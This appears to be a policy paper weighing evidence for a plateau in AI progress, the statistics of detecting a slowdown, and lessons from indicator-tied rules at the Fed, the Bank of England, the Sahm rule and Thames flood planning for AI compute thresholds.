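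Companies disagreed in public about whether scaling was still working. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no deviations from the scaling laws, and Altman posted "there is no wall." Both sides had a stake in the answer. Altman and Anthropic needed investors to believe in scaling, while Sutskever's new company had less money and fewer chips than its rivals and would gain if scaling stopped working.

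Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave TIME two reasons for caution. Only 19 months had passed since OpenAI released GPT-4, compared with 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and another hundredfold increase in computation would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had. He had also gathered from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic that people there had very high hopes, such as a model that could write a PhD thesis, so a model that was exactly on trend could disappoint them.

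Published loss figures now show that the leaks were accurate. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, an improvement about a third as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The loss of OpenAI's main base models then stayed flat for 12 months. Anthropic's denial may still have been true, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, have the same loss. The scaling law relates loss to computation, so a company that trains models of similar size can follow it exactly and see no improvement.

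The November 2024 newspaper reports of a slowdown were right about pretraining loss but wrong about capability. OpenAI's o3, released five months later, had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The time horizons METR measured grew from under an hour to more than two hours by August 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising faster in April 2024, seven months before the newspaper reports. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes an even steeper rise, from 60% to near 100% in one year on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but contaminated problems and faulty checks make that test weak evidence.

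Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor got more of this right than most people did when they wrote *Is AI progress slowing down?* about a month after the reports. They said it was premature to declare model scaling dead, and pretraining did revive in 2026. They also expected that letting models think for longer could bring rapid short-term gains, unevenly spread across fields, and this happened too. Their argument that capability has an extremely weak connection to economic impact looks weaker now. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, although economists have yet to find an effect on national productivity.

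Narayanan and colleagues also argued that industry leaders change their forecasts to suit their interests and are not much better informed than everyone else. The second claim is too strong, because staff at OpenAI knew about Orion's results three months before outsiders could use the model, and their account was correct. But they could not predict from those results what reinforcement learning would achieve. The Obsolete Newsletter came closest at the time, concluding that returns to pretraining seemed to be levelling off but that models like o1 offered another way forward.

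Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, an analysis for Georgetown University's law school, took the reports as mounting evidence that the era of explosive growth might be ending. Because three companies had run into similar trouble, Sparks thought a problem with a single model was an unlikely explanation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, was more cautious, telling TIME, "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains."

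### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were underwhelmed. Wilkins's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* collected the evidence for a plateau. Marcus had not heard many companies say that the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones. Shares in CoreWeave, which runs data centres for OpenAI, had fallen 16%. In a survey that spring, 475 AI researchers had judged that current methods were very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. Wilkins also recalled that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had told a German newspaper in 2023 that the technology had reached a plateau.

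These signals measure different things. The researchers' survey was about where current methods would eventually lead, and a method can improve quickly for years and still fall short of the goal. CoreWeave's shares fell despite a better-than-expected quarter, but that same week its early investors were about to become free to sell, which often pushes a share price down. Marcus's remark about usefulness was the best indicator of the three because it can be tested against customers' spending.

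Neither Anthropic's revenue nor AI capability stalled. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Nine months later, in May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least seven times as long.

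GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling. Its name led people to expect an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was trained with about 70 times as much computation. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, so users' reactions were weak evidence of what a much larger training run would have produced. An official could have learned how much computation OpenAI used only by asking the company.

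Gates's remark was wrong as a claim about capability, since the best capability scores began to rise faster over the next 12 months. But OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed until 2026, so someone with an accurate view of the base models could have made the same remark, and an official who acted on it would have made a mistake.

### Two alarms that are still open

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In the third report, published on 10 November 2026, the 12-person panel concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the reasons: developers are short of new high-quality data, and computation for frontier models costs too much. The panel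 expects the next phase to depend on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time. It also judges that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits do not appear in economic statistics or company returns.

Twelve days later, OpenAI published the loss curve that had begun to fall about seven times faster early in the year. The panel's description of a shift from pretraining to reasoning fits 2024 and 2025 much better than 2026. Its evidence on data is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch AI estimates that the usable stock of text is about 30 times the size of the largest 2024 dataset. The panel has a better case on algorithms, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations and credits better algorithms for most of its recent gains.

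According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel also concluded that few people had foreseen where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace lasts, so it was not predicting a standstill. Its claim about scaling will be right if, by November 2027, larger pretraining runs at several companies have brought less improvement than the scaling law predicts. Continued progress from small models would support the panel's view of algorithms but would not show whether its claim about scaling is right.

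The other open case is whether AI can sustain its own progress. Many researchers expect the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement to outweigh diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that this loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects progress to remain very fast compared with other technologies, but thinks that each further step takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

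In the simplest version of such a loop, a 10% improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another r times as large again, and so on. If r is 1 or more, the improvements never die out. If r is less than 1, they total 10%/(1 − r). If, as estimated, the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger for r to reach 1, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the original 10% becomes 11% to 12.5%. That extra gain would be too small to make up for a serious slowdown in computation or data.

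Other economists disagree. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes growth explosive within six years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would make the software loop strong enough by itself. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, which people could measure. Naam says better data are needed, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that METR (2026) introduced in July, reaches the same conclusion using simple models.

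In September, Naam saw no signs of acceleration, and the evidence since then has been mixed for that view. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply. Neither shows that a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is responsible. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Popst argues that the general speed-up in Epoch AI's index began at least 18 months before coding tools could have helped researchers much. He suspects that the speed-up is temporary, as in the catch-up argument about reinforcement learning.

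A useful test will come when companies can no longer increase their computation so quickly. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year while chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold, and that gap cannot last. When growth in computation slows, progress should slow roughly in step if Naam is right, but hold up if the loop is strong.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly expected too little AI progress, even when nobody was talking about a plateau. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. However, they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate manipulation.

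A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 gave similar results. The institute asked specialists in AI and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, how likely various scores were by the middle of 2025:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability given by AI specialists | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
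| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers have also been unstable. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the group's 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. Naam acknowledges the pattern and says he "could well be next."

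A government could miss a real slowdown if it used forecasts that were too low as its baseline. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising 10 points a year, a panel forecasts a rise of 5, and the actual rise is 6. Progress has slowed by 40%, but the government would still report that AI was beating expectations. The baseline should come from past measurements, with forecasts tracked as a separate signal.

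### Plateaus that were real

The AI alarms since 2022 show how often signals of a plateau in capability have been wrong, but not how often they would catch a real one, because capability has not flattened in that time. Computer processors provide a real case. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter, provided that they lowered the voltage in proportion. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to

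C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Shrinking every dimension 1.4-fold divides C and V by 1.4 and lets f rise 1.4-fold. Power per transistor then falls by 1.4², or about half. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip gives off the same heat and runs 1.4 times as fast.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because transistors leak current even when they are switched off, and the leakage rises exponentially as the voltage that turns them on is lowered. With the supply voltage stuck, a transistor that is 1.4 times smaller and 1.4 times faster uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat.

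Heat was the earliest signal that growth in processor clock speeds would slow. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that chips on the existing path would be as hot for their size as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Early in 2004 a new Pentium 4 with smaller transistors ran hotter than the one it replaced at the same clock speed. Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's planned successor that May and a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October, so the fastest version ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Clock speeds had risen about 15-fold between 1996 and 2002. After 2004, Intel took 18 years to raise them another 1.6-fold.

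Transistor counts did not show the slowdown in computing, because the number on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years. The slowdown was visible in the speed of a single processor core. John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook puts its growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% until 2015 and only 3.5% after that.

Manufacturers instead put several cores on a chip, but this helped only programs that could split up their work. If 90% of a program can run in parallel, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Extra cores more than made up for the lost gains in graphics and neural network training, where nearly all the work runs in parallel, but not in many ordinary programs. Processors had flattened permanently on one measure while total computing power kept growing. This resembles OpenAI's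 flat loss and rising capability in 2024 and 2025, except that the loss later began to fall again.

AI research has had real plateaus too. Sparks describes two "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after high hopes. The second followed a boom in expert systems, programs meant to imitate a specialist's judgment, and in the costly machines that ran them. At a conference in 1984, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that excessive enthusiasm would end in another collapse, which came within three years. The machines made unpredictable errors in new situations, and cheaper workstations could do the same jobs. So an expert's general warning can be right and come early enough to be useful. The difference between this warning and Marcus's in 2022 is easier to see in hindsight, though buyers in the 1980s already had a cheaper way to do the work.

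### The record of each signal

The lead time in the table is how long before the event the signal appeared. If the event never happened, there is no lead time.

| Signal | Past alarms | Outcome | Lead time | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Leaks about Orion, November 2024 | Right about loss at OpenAI until early 2026, wrong about capability | Three months before release, for insiders | Effort moved to reinforcement learning |
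| Yearly gains on a benchmark | Walls drawn from MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores, 2025 | False; harder tests showed continued gains | None | The test's ceiling |
| Experts' general arguments | Marcus, 2022; Schank and Minsky, 1984 | False within a year in 2022; right in 1984 | Up to three years | No date or measure to check |
| Reception of a new flagship | GPT-5, August 2025 | False; time horizons grew at least sevenfold in nine months | None | Inflated expectations and a smaller training run |
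| Supply of text | Exhaustion forecast for the mid-2020s | Forecasters moved the date to 2028 | Unknown | Better filtering and repeated use of text |
| Growth in training computation | CSET's slowdown in the early 2020s | False; growth continued at about fivefold a year | None | Short series |
| Capital spending and share prices | Fibre boom, 2000 | Spending collapsed while the technology kept improving | None for the technology | Debt and excess capacity |
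| Forecasting panels | Low forecasts in 2021 and 2022 | Progress was much faster in language and mathematics | None | Caution about rapid change |
| Heat per unit of chip area | Intel's warning, 2001 | Right; clock speeds stalled at the end of 2004 | Almost four years | Several cores replaced faster ones |

The physical signal has the best record, because engineers could use the formula to calculate the effect of a fixed voltage. The nearest equivalent in AI is to compare a model's loss with the loss that the scaling law predicts for the computation used to train it. Lorica thinks pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while benchmarks have become obsolete. That is fair for 2026, but in 2024 pretraining loss produced the most convincing false alarm about capability in the table.

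### How long detection takes

Even a perfectly chosen indicator needs time to reveal a slowdown. Suppose an index has been rising at a steady rate and then loses Δb points a year from its slope. After t years it is Δb·t points below the old trend. Individual readings also scatter around the trend by σ points, their standard deviation. If an official raises the alarm when a reading falls k standard deviations below the trend, the slowdown reaches that threshold when Δb·t = kσ, so

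t ≈ kσ/Δb

If an index that rises 15 points a year slows to 7, Δb is 8. With σ = 2 and k = 2, detection takes 4/8 of a year, or six months. If the index slows only to 11 and the readings are twice as noisy, Δb and σ are both 4, and detection takes 8/4 = 2 years. At the growth rates above, OpenAI's computing power would increase 16-fold in that time.

These times are optimistic, because a reading taken at exactly that moment has only an even chance of falling below the threshold. For a chance of about 84%, the shortfall must be one standard deviation larger, which means nine months in the first case and three years in the second.

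The formula also assumes that the official knows the old slope exactly. If the slope is uncertain by 2 points a year, the error in the extrapolated trend grows over time, as the gap does. In the first case, detection then takes about seven months instead of six. In the second, the gap never becomes large enough to detect, because twice the uncertainty in the slope equals the full slowdown of 4 points a year. To detect it, an official would need a longer or cleaner record from before the slowdown. METR's estimate that Anthropic sped up by between 1.3 and 3 times suggests how uncertain recent slopes are.

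When annual growth in single-core speed dropped from 52% to 23%, processors fell about 19% further behind the old trend each year. If individual products varied by about 15% around the trend, the change would have crossed a threshold of two standard deviations after roughly 17 months. Gelsinger warned about heat more than two years before the slowdown began.

### How often the alarm is false

A lower threshold shortens the wait, but it lets through more noise. If readings follow the normal distribution, chance alone puts one of them two standard deviations or more below the trend 2.3% of the time. For ten independent indicators checked every quarter, that is 40 checks a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

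1 − 0.977^40 ≈ 60%

Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but it lengthens detection by half, to nine months in one case and three years in the other. Governments could instead keep the lower threshold and act only when two of the ten indicators cross it in the same quarter. That cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 8% a year, provided the indicators are independent.

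How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how often flattening occurs. If flattening begins in 10% of years, an indicator that detects 60% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 20% of ordinary years would average 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones per hundred years, so any one alarm would have a 25% chance of being real. If a second, independent indicator with the same record had to go off too, an average of 3.6 correct alarms and 3.6 false ones would remain, raising the chance to 50%. Requiring a third would raise it to 75%.

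The 10%, 60% and 20% are assumptions. AI capability has not generally flattened since 2022, so the hit rate cannot be estimated from the AI record. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. An official who checked two or three independent indicators every quarter, with a threshold of two standard deviations, would have about a 20% chance of a false alarm each year. Checking all ten would raise that to 60%, and an alarm would then raise the probability of a real flattening only from 10% to 15%, even if the system caught 95% of them.

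A second signal adds less when it is correlated with the first, because the two often go off for the same reason. If they always agree, the second adds nothing and the probability of a real flattening stays at 25%. Suppose instead that, once the first signal has gone off, the second follows in 80% of real flattenings and 60% of false alarms. Then 4.8 real cases and 10.8 false ones remain out of the original hundred years, and the probability is 31%, compared with 50% if the signals were independent.

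Averaging indicators reduces noise less when their errors are correlated. The average of ten independent indicators has about a third of the noise of a single one. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has about three quarters of the noise, which is more than the average of two independent indicators would have. Adding more indicators with the same correlation could not reduce the noise below that of two independent ones.

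The November 2024 reports in The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg described the same few companies in the same weeks, partly through the same kind of source. Much of what they described also had one cause, a pause in the growth of base models while developers turned to reasoning. Counting the reports as three independent signals would have raised a 10% prior probability of flattening to 75%. Even a check across companies would not have exposed the error, because between June 2024 and February 2025 the loss of the main released models did not change at either OpenAI or Anthropic, while capability rose at both.

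## Rules tied to indicators in other fields

Public bodies in other fields have tied decisions to indicators for decades, using much longer data series than AI has. Central banks have linked interest rates to unemployment, the economist Claudia Sahm has proposed linking stimulus payments to it, and flood planners have linked construction to sea level. In each case, the alternative was to wait and decide when the time came.

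### Why governments bind themselves

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can end up worse off by making the best choice at every moment than by following a rule. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, because the plan that looks best at the start stops being the best one once people have acted on it.

One of their examples is housing on a flood plain, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose 1,000 households would each gain £20,000 by building on cheap land beside a river. Without levees, floods would cost them £100,000 each, or £100 million in all. Levees would cost taxpayers £60 million. The government announces that it will never build them. But once the houses are there, levees would prevent more damage than they cost, so a sensible government builds them. The households foresee this and move in. They gain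 £20 million, taxpayers pay £60 million, and the country is £40 million worse off than if nobody had built there. If a law had ruled out the levees, and everyone had believed it, the households would have stayed away because their expected losses would have exceeded their gains.

The government in this example considers all the future effects of each decision. It goes wrong because it decides after households have acted on their guess about what it will do. Kydland and Prescott found the same problem in monetary policy. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank is therefore tempted to create surprise inflation, people learn to expect it, and the country gets higher inflation without lower unemployment.

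A rule can respond to events. Economists count a plan as a rule if it fixes in advance how policy will react to different circumstances, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*. Indicators are useful in such rules because they let the public check whether those circumstances have occurred.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

By 2012 the US Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It could still make borrowing cheaper by persuading people that the rate would stay there, but a promise to keep it there is time-inconsistent too, because a central bank has most reason to break it when the economy recovers. The Fed first tied its promise to dates. In August 2011 it said that the rate was unlikely to change until at least mid-2013, and it later extended the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to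 job gains*. Borrowers could not tell from a date what the Fed would do if the recovery came early or late.

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep the rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as

- unemployment was above 6.5%,
- projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and
- longer-term inflation expectations remained stable.

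On the Fed's own forecasts, this still meant raising rates in 2015. Unemployment then fell faster than expected, to 7% in November 2013 and 6.7% by the March 2014 meeting, while inflation stayed below the 2% goal. In December 2013 the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told reporters that the numbers were "thresholds, not triggers" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference*, 2013). Crossing one would only lead the Fed to consider an increase, and it now expected to keep rates near zero "well past" 6.5%. When a reporter asked why the Fed did not name a second, lower number, Bernanke said that by then it would also want to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, wages and long-term unemployment.

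The difficulty was that unemployment can fall without anyone finding a job, because the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 70 people in a workforce of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 7%. If six of them give up looking, it becomes 64/994, or 6.4%, which is below the Fed's threshold. Bernanke said that discouragement was probably one cause of the fall in the share of Americans working or looking for work, along with an ageing population.

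In March 2014 the Fed dropped its 6.5% unemployment threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. Its new chair, Janet Yellen, thought the threshold had worked well while unemployment was far above it. Officials could easily promise not to raise rates while unemployment was above 6.5%, because they knew the economy was then nowhere near full employment. As unemployment neared the threshold, people wanted to know what would happen next, and they could not learn that from the threshold. Narayana Kocherlakota, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the new wording. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote* (2014), he argued that the wording weakened the credibility of the 2% inflation target and made policy more uncertain.

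The Fed kept its promise. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. But the promise applied only until the threshold was reached, and the Fed had full discretion afterwards.

### The Bank of England's 7%

The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, saying it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then around 8%, had fallen to 7%. It also set three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the promise: a forecast that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay near the target, or a warning from the Bank's financial stability committee that low rates had become dangerous. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the Bank chose unemployment because the figure is fairly steady, statisticians rarely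 revise it much, and the public understands it.

The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach the threshold. City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reports the first two forecasts below.

| Forecast made in | Forecaster | When unemployment would reach 7% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Bank of England | Not before summer 2016 |
| November 2013 | Bank of England | Two in five chance by the end of 2014 |
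| January 2014 | Economists polled by Reuters | February 2015 |
| February 2014 | Bank of England | By spring 2014 |

Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, about six months after the announcement. The Bank's forecast was wrong mainly because it had expected output per worker to pick up as the economy recovered, so that companies could meet much of the extra demand with the staff they had. Instead, companies hired almost half a million people.

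Suppose unemployment is 8%, the workforce grows by 0.5% a year and output grows by 2%. If productivity rises by 1.5%, companies need only 0.5% more workers and unemployment stays at 8%. If productivity does not rise, they need 2% more workers and unemployment falls to about 6.6% within a year. The same output growth can therefore leave unemployment above the threshold for years or push it below the threshold within one. When the Bank chose the indicator, it called the outlook for productivity highly uncertain.

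The 7% unemployment threshold was meant to show when the economy had used up most of its spare capacity, but unemployment was an incomplete measure of that too. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) estimated that spare capacity was still 1 to 1.5% of national output, partly because many employees wanted longer hours. The Bank had also lowered its estimate of the unemployment rate that the economy could sustain, to between 6% and 6.5%. It then replaced the threshold with a general promise that any increases in interest rates would be gradual. It did not raise its rate above 0.5% until August 2018.

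The threshold worked as a prompt to review policy, and the review led to a sensible decision to wait. It informed the public poorly, because the Bank had attached a forecast that unemployment would reach it in 2016. By January 2014 financial markets had brought forward their expected date for the first rate increase to spring 2015. Economists polled by Reuters had brought forward their date for 7% unemployment but not for the first increase, so they at least seem to have understood that reaching the threshold would not automatically lead to an increase.

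### The Sahm rule

Sahm's 2019 chapter, *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed that the US government pay people automatically when unemployment rose by a set amount, with the details settled beforehand. The government had sent people money in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but Congress had to pass a new law each time. In 2008 the tax authority estimated that, once the details were settled, it would need 60 days just to program its computers. Sahm's main argument for automatic payments was speed, not time inconsistency.

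The rule compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. It signals a recession when

latest average − lowest average ≥ 0.50 percentage points

Averaging over three months smooths out random variation. Measuring the rise instead of the level means that the rule, unlike the 7% threshold, still works if the normal rate of unemployment changes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the rule signalled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It also signalled a few months early twice, in December 1959 and October 1969. It signalled in November 1976 too, but no recession followed.

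The Sahm rule gave another signal in July 2024. Unemployment averaged 4.13% over the latest three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%). The lowest average in the previous year was 3.60%, so the reading was 0.53. Sahm did not believe that the country was in recession. Four days before the data came out, *Wall Street is worrying about the ‘Sahm Rule,’ which predicts recessions* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her view that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were probably exaggerating the signal. When more people start looking for work, unemployment can rise even while employment grows.

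The other evidence was mixed. About a third of the increase in unemployment over the year came from people entering or re-entering the workforce, and almost two thirds from people who had lost jobs. But employment and output were still growing, and layoffs were lower than before the pandemic. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates American recessions, has not declared one since that of early 2020. The signal did pick up some weakness. In *A Year With No Jobs* (2026), Sahm expected revised figures to show that hiring in the summer and autumn of 2024 had been notably weaker than first reported.

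The rule's record looks weaker if we count only what happened after Sahm published it. She chose the formula knowing about every recession up to 2009, which partly explains why it fits them well. Since 2019 it has correctly signalled one recession, in 2020, and given one false alarm. The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory requires the relationship to hold, and that it is based on only a few recessions.

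Congress had not adopted the proposal, so the false alarm cost nothing. Automatic payments would have cost 0.7% of national output, or about $200 billion in 2024. Sahm had limited the damage from such an error in two ways. A second year of payments required unemployment to rise by a further two percentage points, which did not happen. She also offered a version in which Congress would agree on the size and delivery of the payments beforehand, then vote on whether to release them when the signal came. This version would have saved much of the preparation time and let Congress withhold the payments in 2024.

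An indicator can also be missing when officials need it. In November 2025 the Sahm rule reading was 0.43, close to the trigger, but the October entry in Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* is blank because a government shutdown had stopped the survey. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) puts the latest reading at zero. An automatic rule needs a provision for missing data, since a company or agency could otherwise keep the rule from triggering by not reporting.

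### The Thames Estuary and the time it takes to build

Stimulus payments can go out within weeks, but flood defences take decades, so planners have to act long before the old defences fail. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took almost 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that protects London from tidal surges and began working in 1982.

The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan allowed for the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres over the century, but also considered a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency set out several options rather than building for one forecast, and it monitored ten indicators, including mean sea level, surge heights, river flow, the condition of the defences and development on the flood plain. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that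 development there will keep growing, because everyone expects the government to defend London.

The decision point is the latest date at which officials can choose a new defence and still have enough lead time for design, legal consent, finance and construction before they need it. In the 2012 plan, the agency intended to choose a replacement or upgrade for the barrier around 2050 and have it working by 2070. Its monitoring later found that sea-level rise was accelerating. In the 2023 update, the agency kept the 2070 date but moved the decision to 2040, which extends the lead time from 20 years to 30. It also brought forward the raising of river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

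A decision point can also be a sea level. If H is the highest rise that the existing defences can cope with, v the rate of rise and T the lead time, officials must decide when the sea has risen by

H − v·T

This example assumes that the defences can cope with an invented figure of 60 centimetres above the 2020 level, and that replacing them takes 30 years. The middle row was chosen to match the plan's dates.

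| Rate of rise | Defences reach their limit | Latest date to decide | Rise by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year | 2120 | 2090 | 42 cm |
| 12 mm a year | 2070 | 2040 | 24 cm |
| 20 mm a year | 2050 | 2020 | None |

If the agency had fixed its trigger at 42 centimetres and the sea then rose at 12 millimetres a year, the remaining 18 centimetres would take only 15 years, half the time needed to build. A trigger for a slow project therefore has to account for how fast the indicator is changing as well as its level.

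Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat generalised this approach in 2013 as dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and illustrated it with water management in the Dutch Rhine delta. Planners first work out the conditions under which each possible measure would stop meeting its objective, called its adaptation tipping point. In the table, this is 60 centimetres in every row. They then use scenarios to estimate when the tipping point would arrive, which gives the measure a "sell-by date", here 2050, 2070 or 2120. After mapping the routes from each measure to the ones that could replace it, they choose a first step that leaves good routes open, and monitor signposts to see when to change measures.

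The first steps are usually cheap. For the Thames, they include maintaining existing walls and keeping land free for future defences. The agency will then have somewhere to build if the sea rises quickly, and will have spent little on options it doesn't need if the sea rises slowly.

Even a physical indicator can mislead. Engineers would like to keep the average number of Thames Barrier closures at or below 50 a year, because frequent use leaves less time for maintenance. They closed it 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but 41 of those closures were to help drain heavy river flow during a very wet winter, and only nine were against tidal surges. An official who counted closures without checking their causes might have wrongly concluded that the sea had already risen too far for the barrier to cope.

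### Automatic steps and reviews

The Fed, the Bank of England and the Environment Agency all used an indicator to start a review, whereas Sahm's main proposal would have acted automatically. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the loss from waiting for a review when it is real, and F the cost of acting when it is false. Acting automatically is better if

p·D > (1 − p)·F

Since 1960, the Sahm rule has correctly signalled nine recessions and given two false alarms, so p, the chance that an alarm is real, is about 82%. An automatic payment is then worthwhile if delay costs more than about a fifth as much as a false alarm. If p is only 25%, as in the earlier example of a single AI indicator, delay would have to cost more than three times as much as a false alarm.

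F depends heavily on whether officials can reverse the step. A central bank that raises rates too soon can cut them a month later, though some harm will remain, but a government that builds an unnecessary barrier cannot get the money back. This favours automatic triggers for small, reversible steps and a review before large, permanent ones. Sahm's graduated payments reduce F by limiting how much money goes out on one signal, and the Environment Agency's cheap first steps reduce it by postponing construction.

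A promise to review a policy gives people much less reason to change what they do beforehand than a firm commitment does, and the formula leaves this out. In the flood-plain example, a government that promised only to "review" the case for levees after the houses went up would deter nobody, because everyone could predict the result. The Fed's thresholds were firm while unemployment was high, when officials had no wish to raise rates anyway, and gave way to discretion when the decision became difficult. A review may be enough if the rule is meant only to make officials look at a question in time, as on the Thames.

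A long history of data helps officials set a threshold, but the indicator's meaning can still change. Monthly American unemployment figures go back to 1948 and tide-gauge records near the mouth of the Thames to the 1830s, while OpenAI's published loss series covers 13 models from four years. The Bank of England also had decades of unemployment data, but its forecast of when unemployment would reach its threshold was wrong by more than two years because the link between output and jobs had changed after the financial crisis. Sea level is a safer basis for a rule mainly because engineers can use the height of the walls and gates to calculate how much water they will hold back.

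## How governments could commit in advance on AI

Governments already tie some AI rules to an indicator, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, set the threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers chose these numbers when more computation reliably meant a more capable model. Some, but not all, kinds of flattening would break that link.

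### Policies that assume scaling will continue

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers liked this measure. Companies needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity to scale up pretraining, so regulators could see who was doing it, and the scaling laws roughly predicted the result. The rules could therefore stay narrow and apply to a few rich companies.

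Caputo thinks such rules would still work if progress stalled completely, because there would be few new capabilities to govern, or if pretraining recovered. They would fail if pretraining stopped producing gains while capability kept rising by other means. OpenAI's o1, for example, was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss. Caputo also expects that in this case leading companies would need fewer chips, newcomers could afford to catch up, and regulators would have to watch many more developers.

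Pretraining recovered in 2026, but the thresholds still became less useful because better algorithms let developers reach a lower loss with less computation. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, so a model near the frontier can fall outside the Californian and New York definitions. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but Caputo expects officials to rely mostly on the threshold in practice because they cannot evaluate every model.

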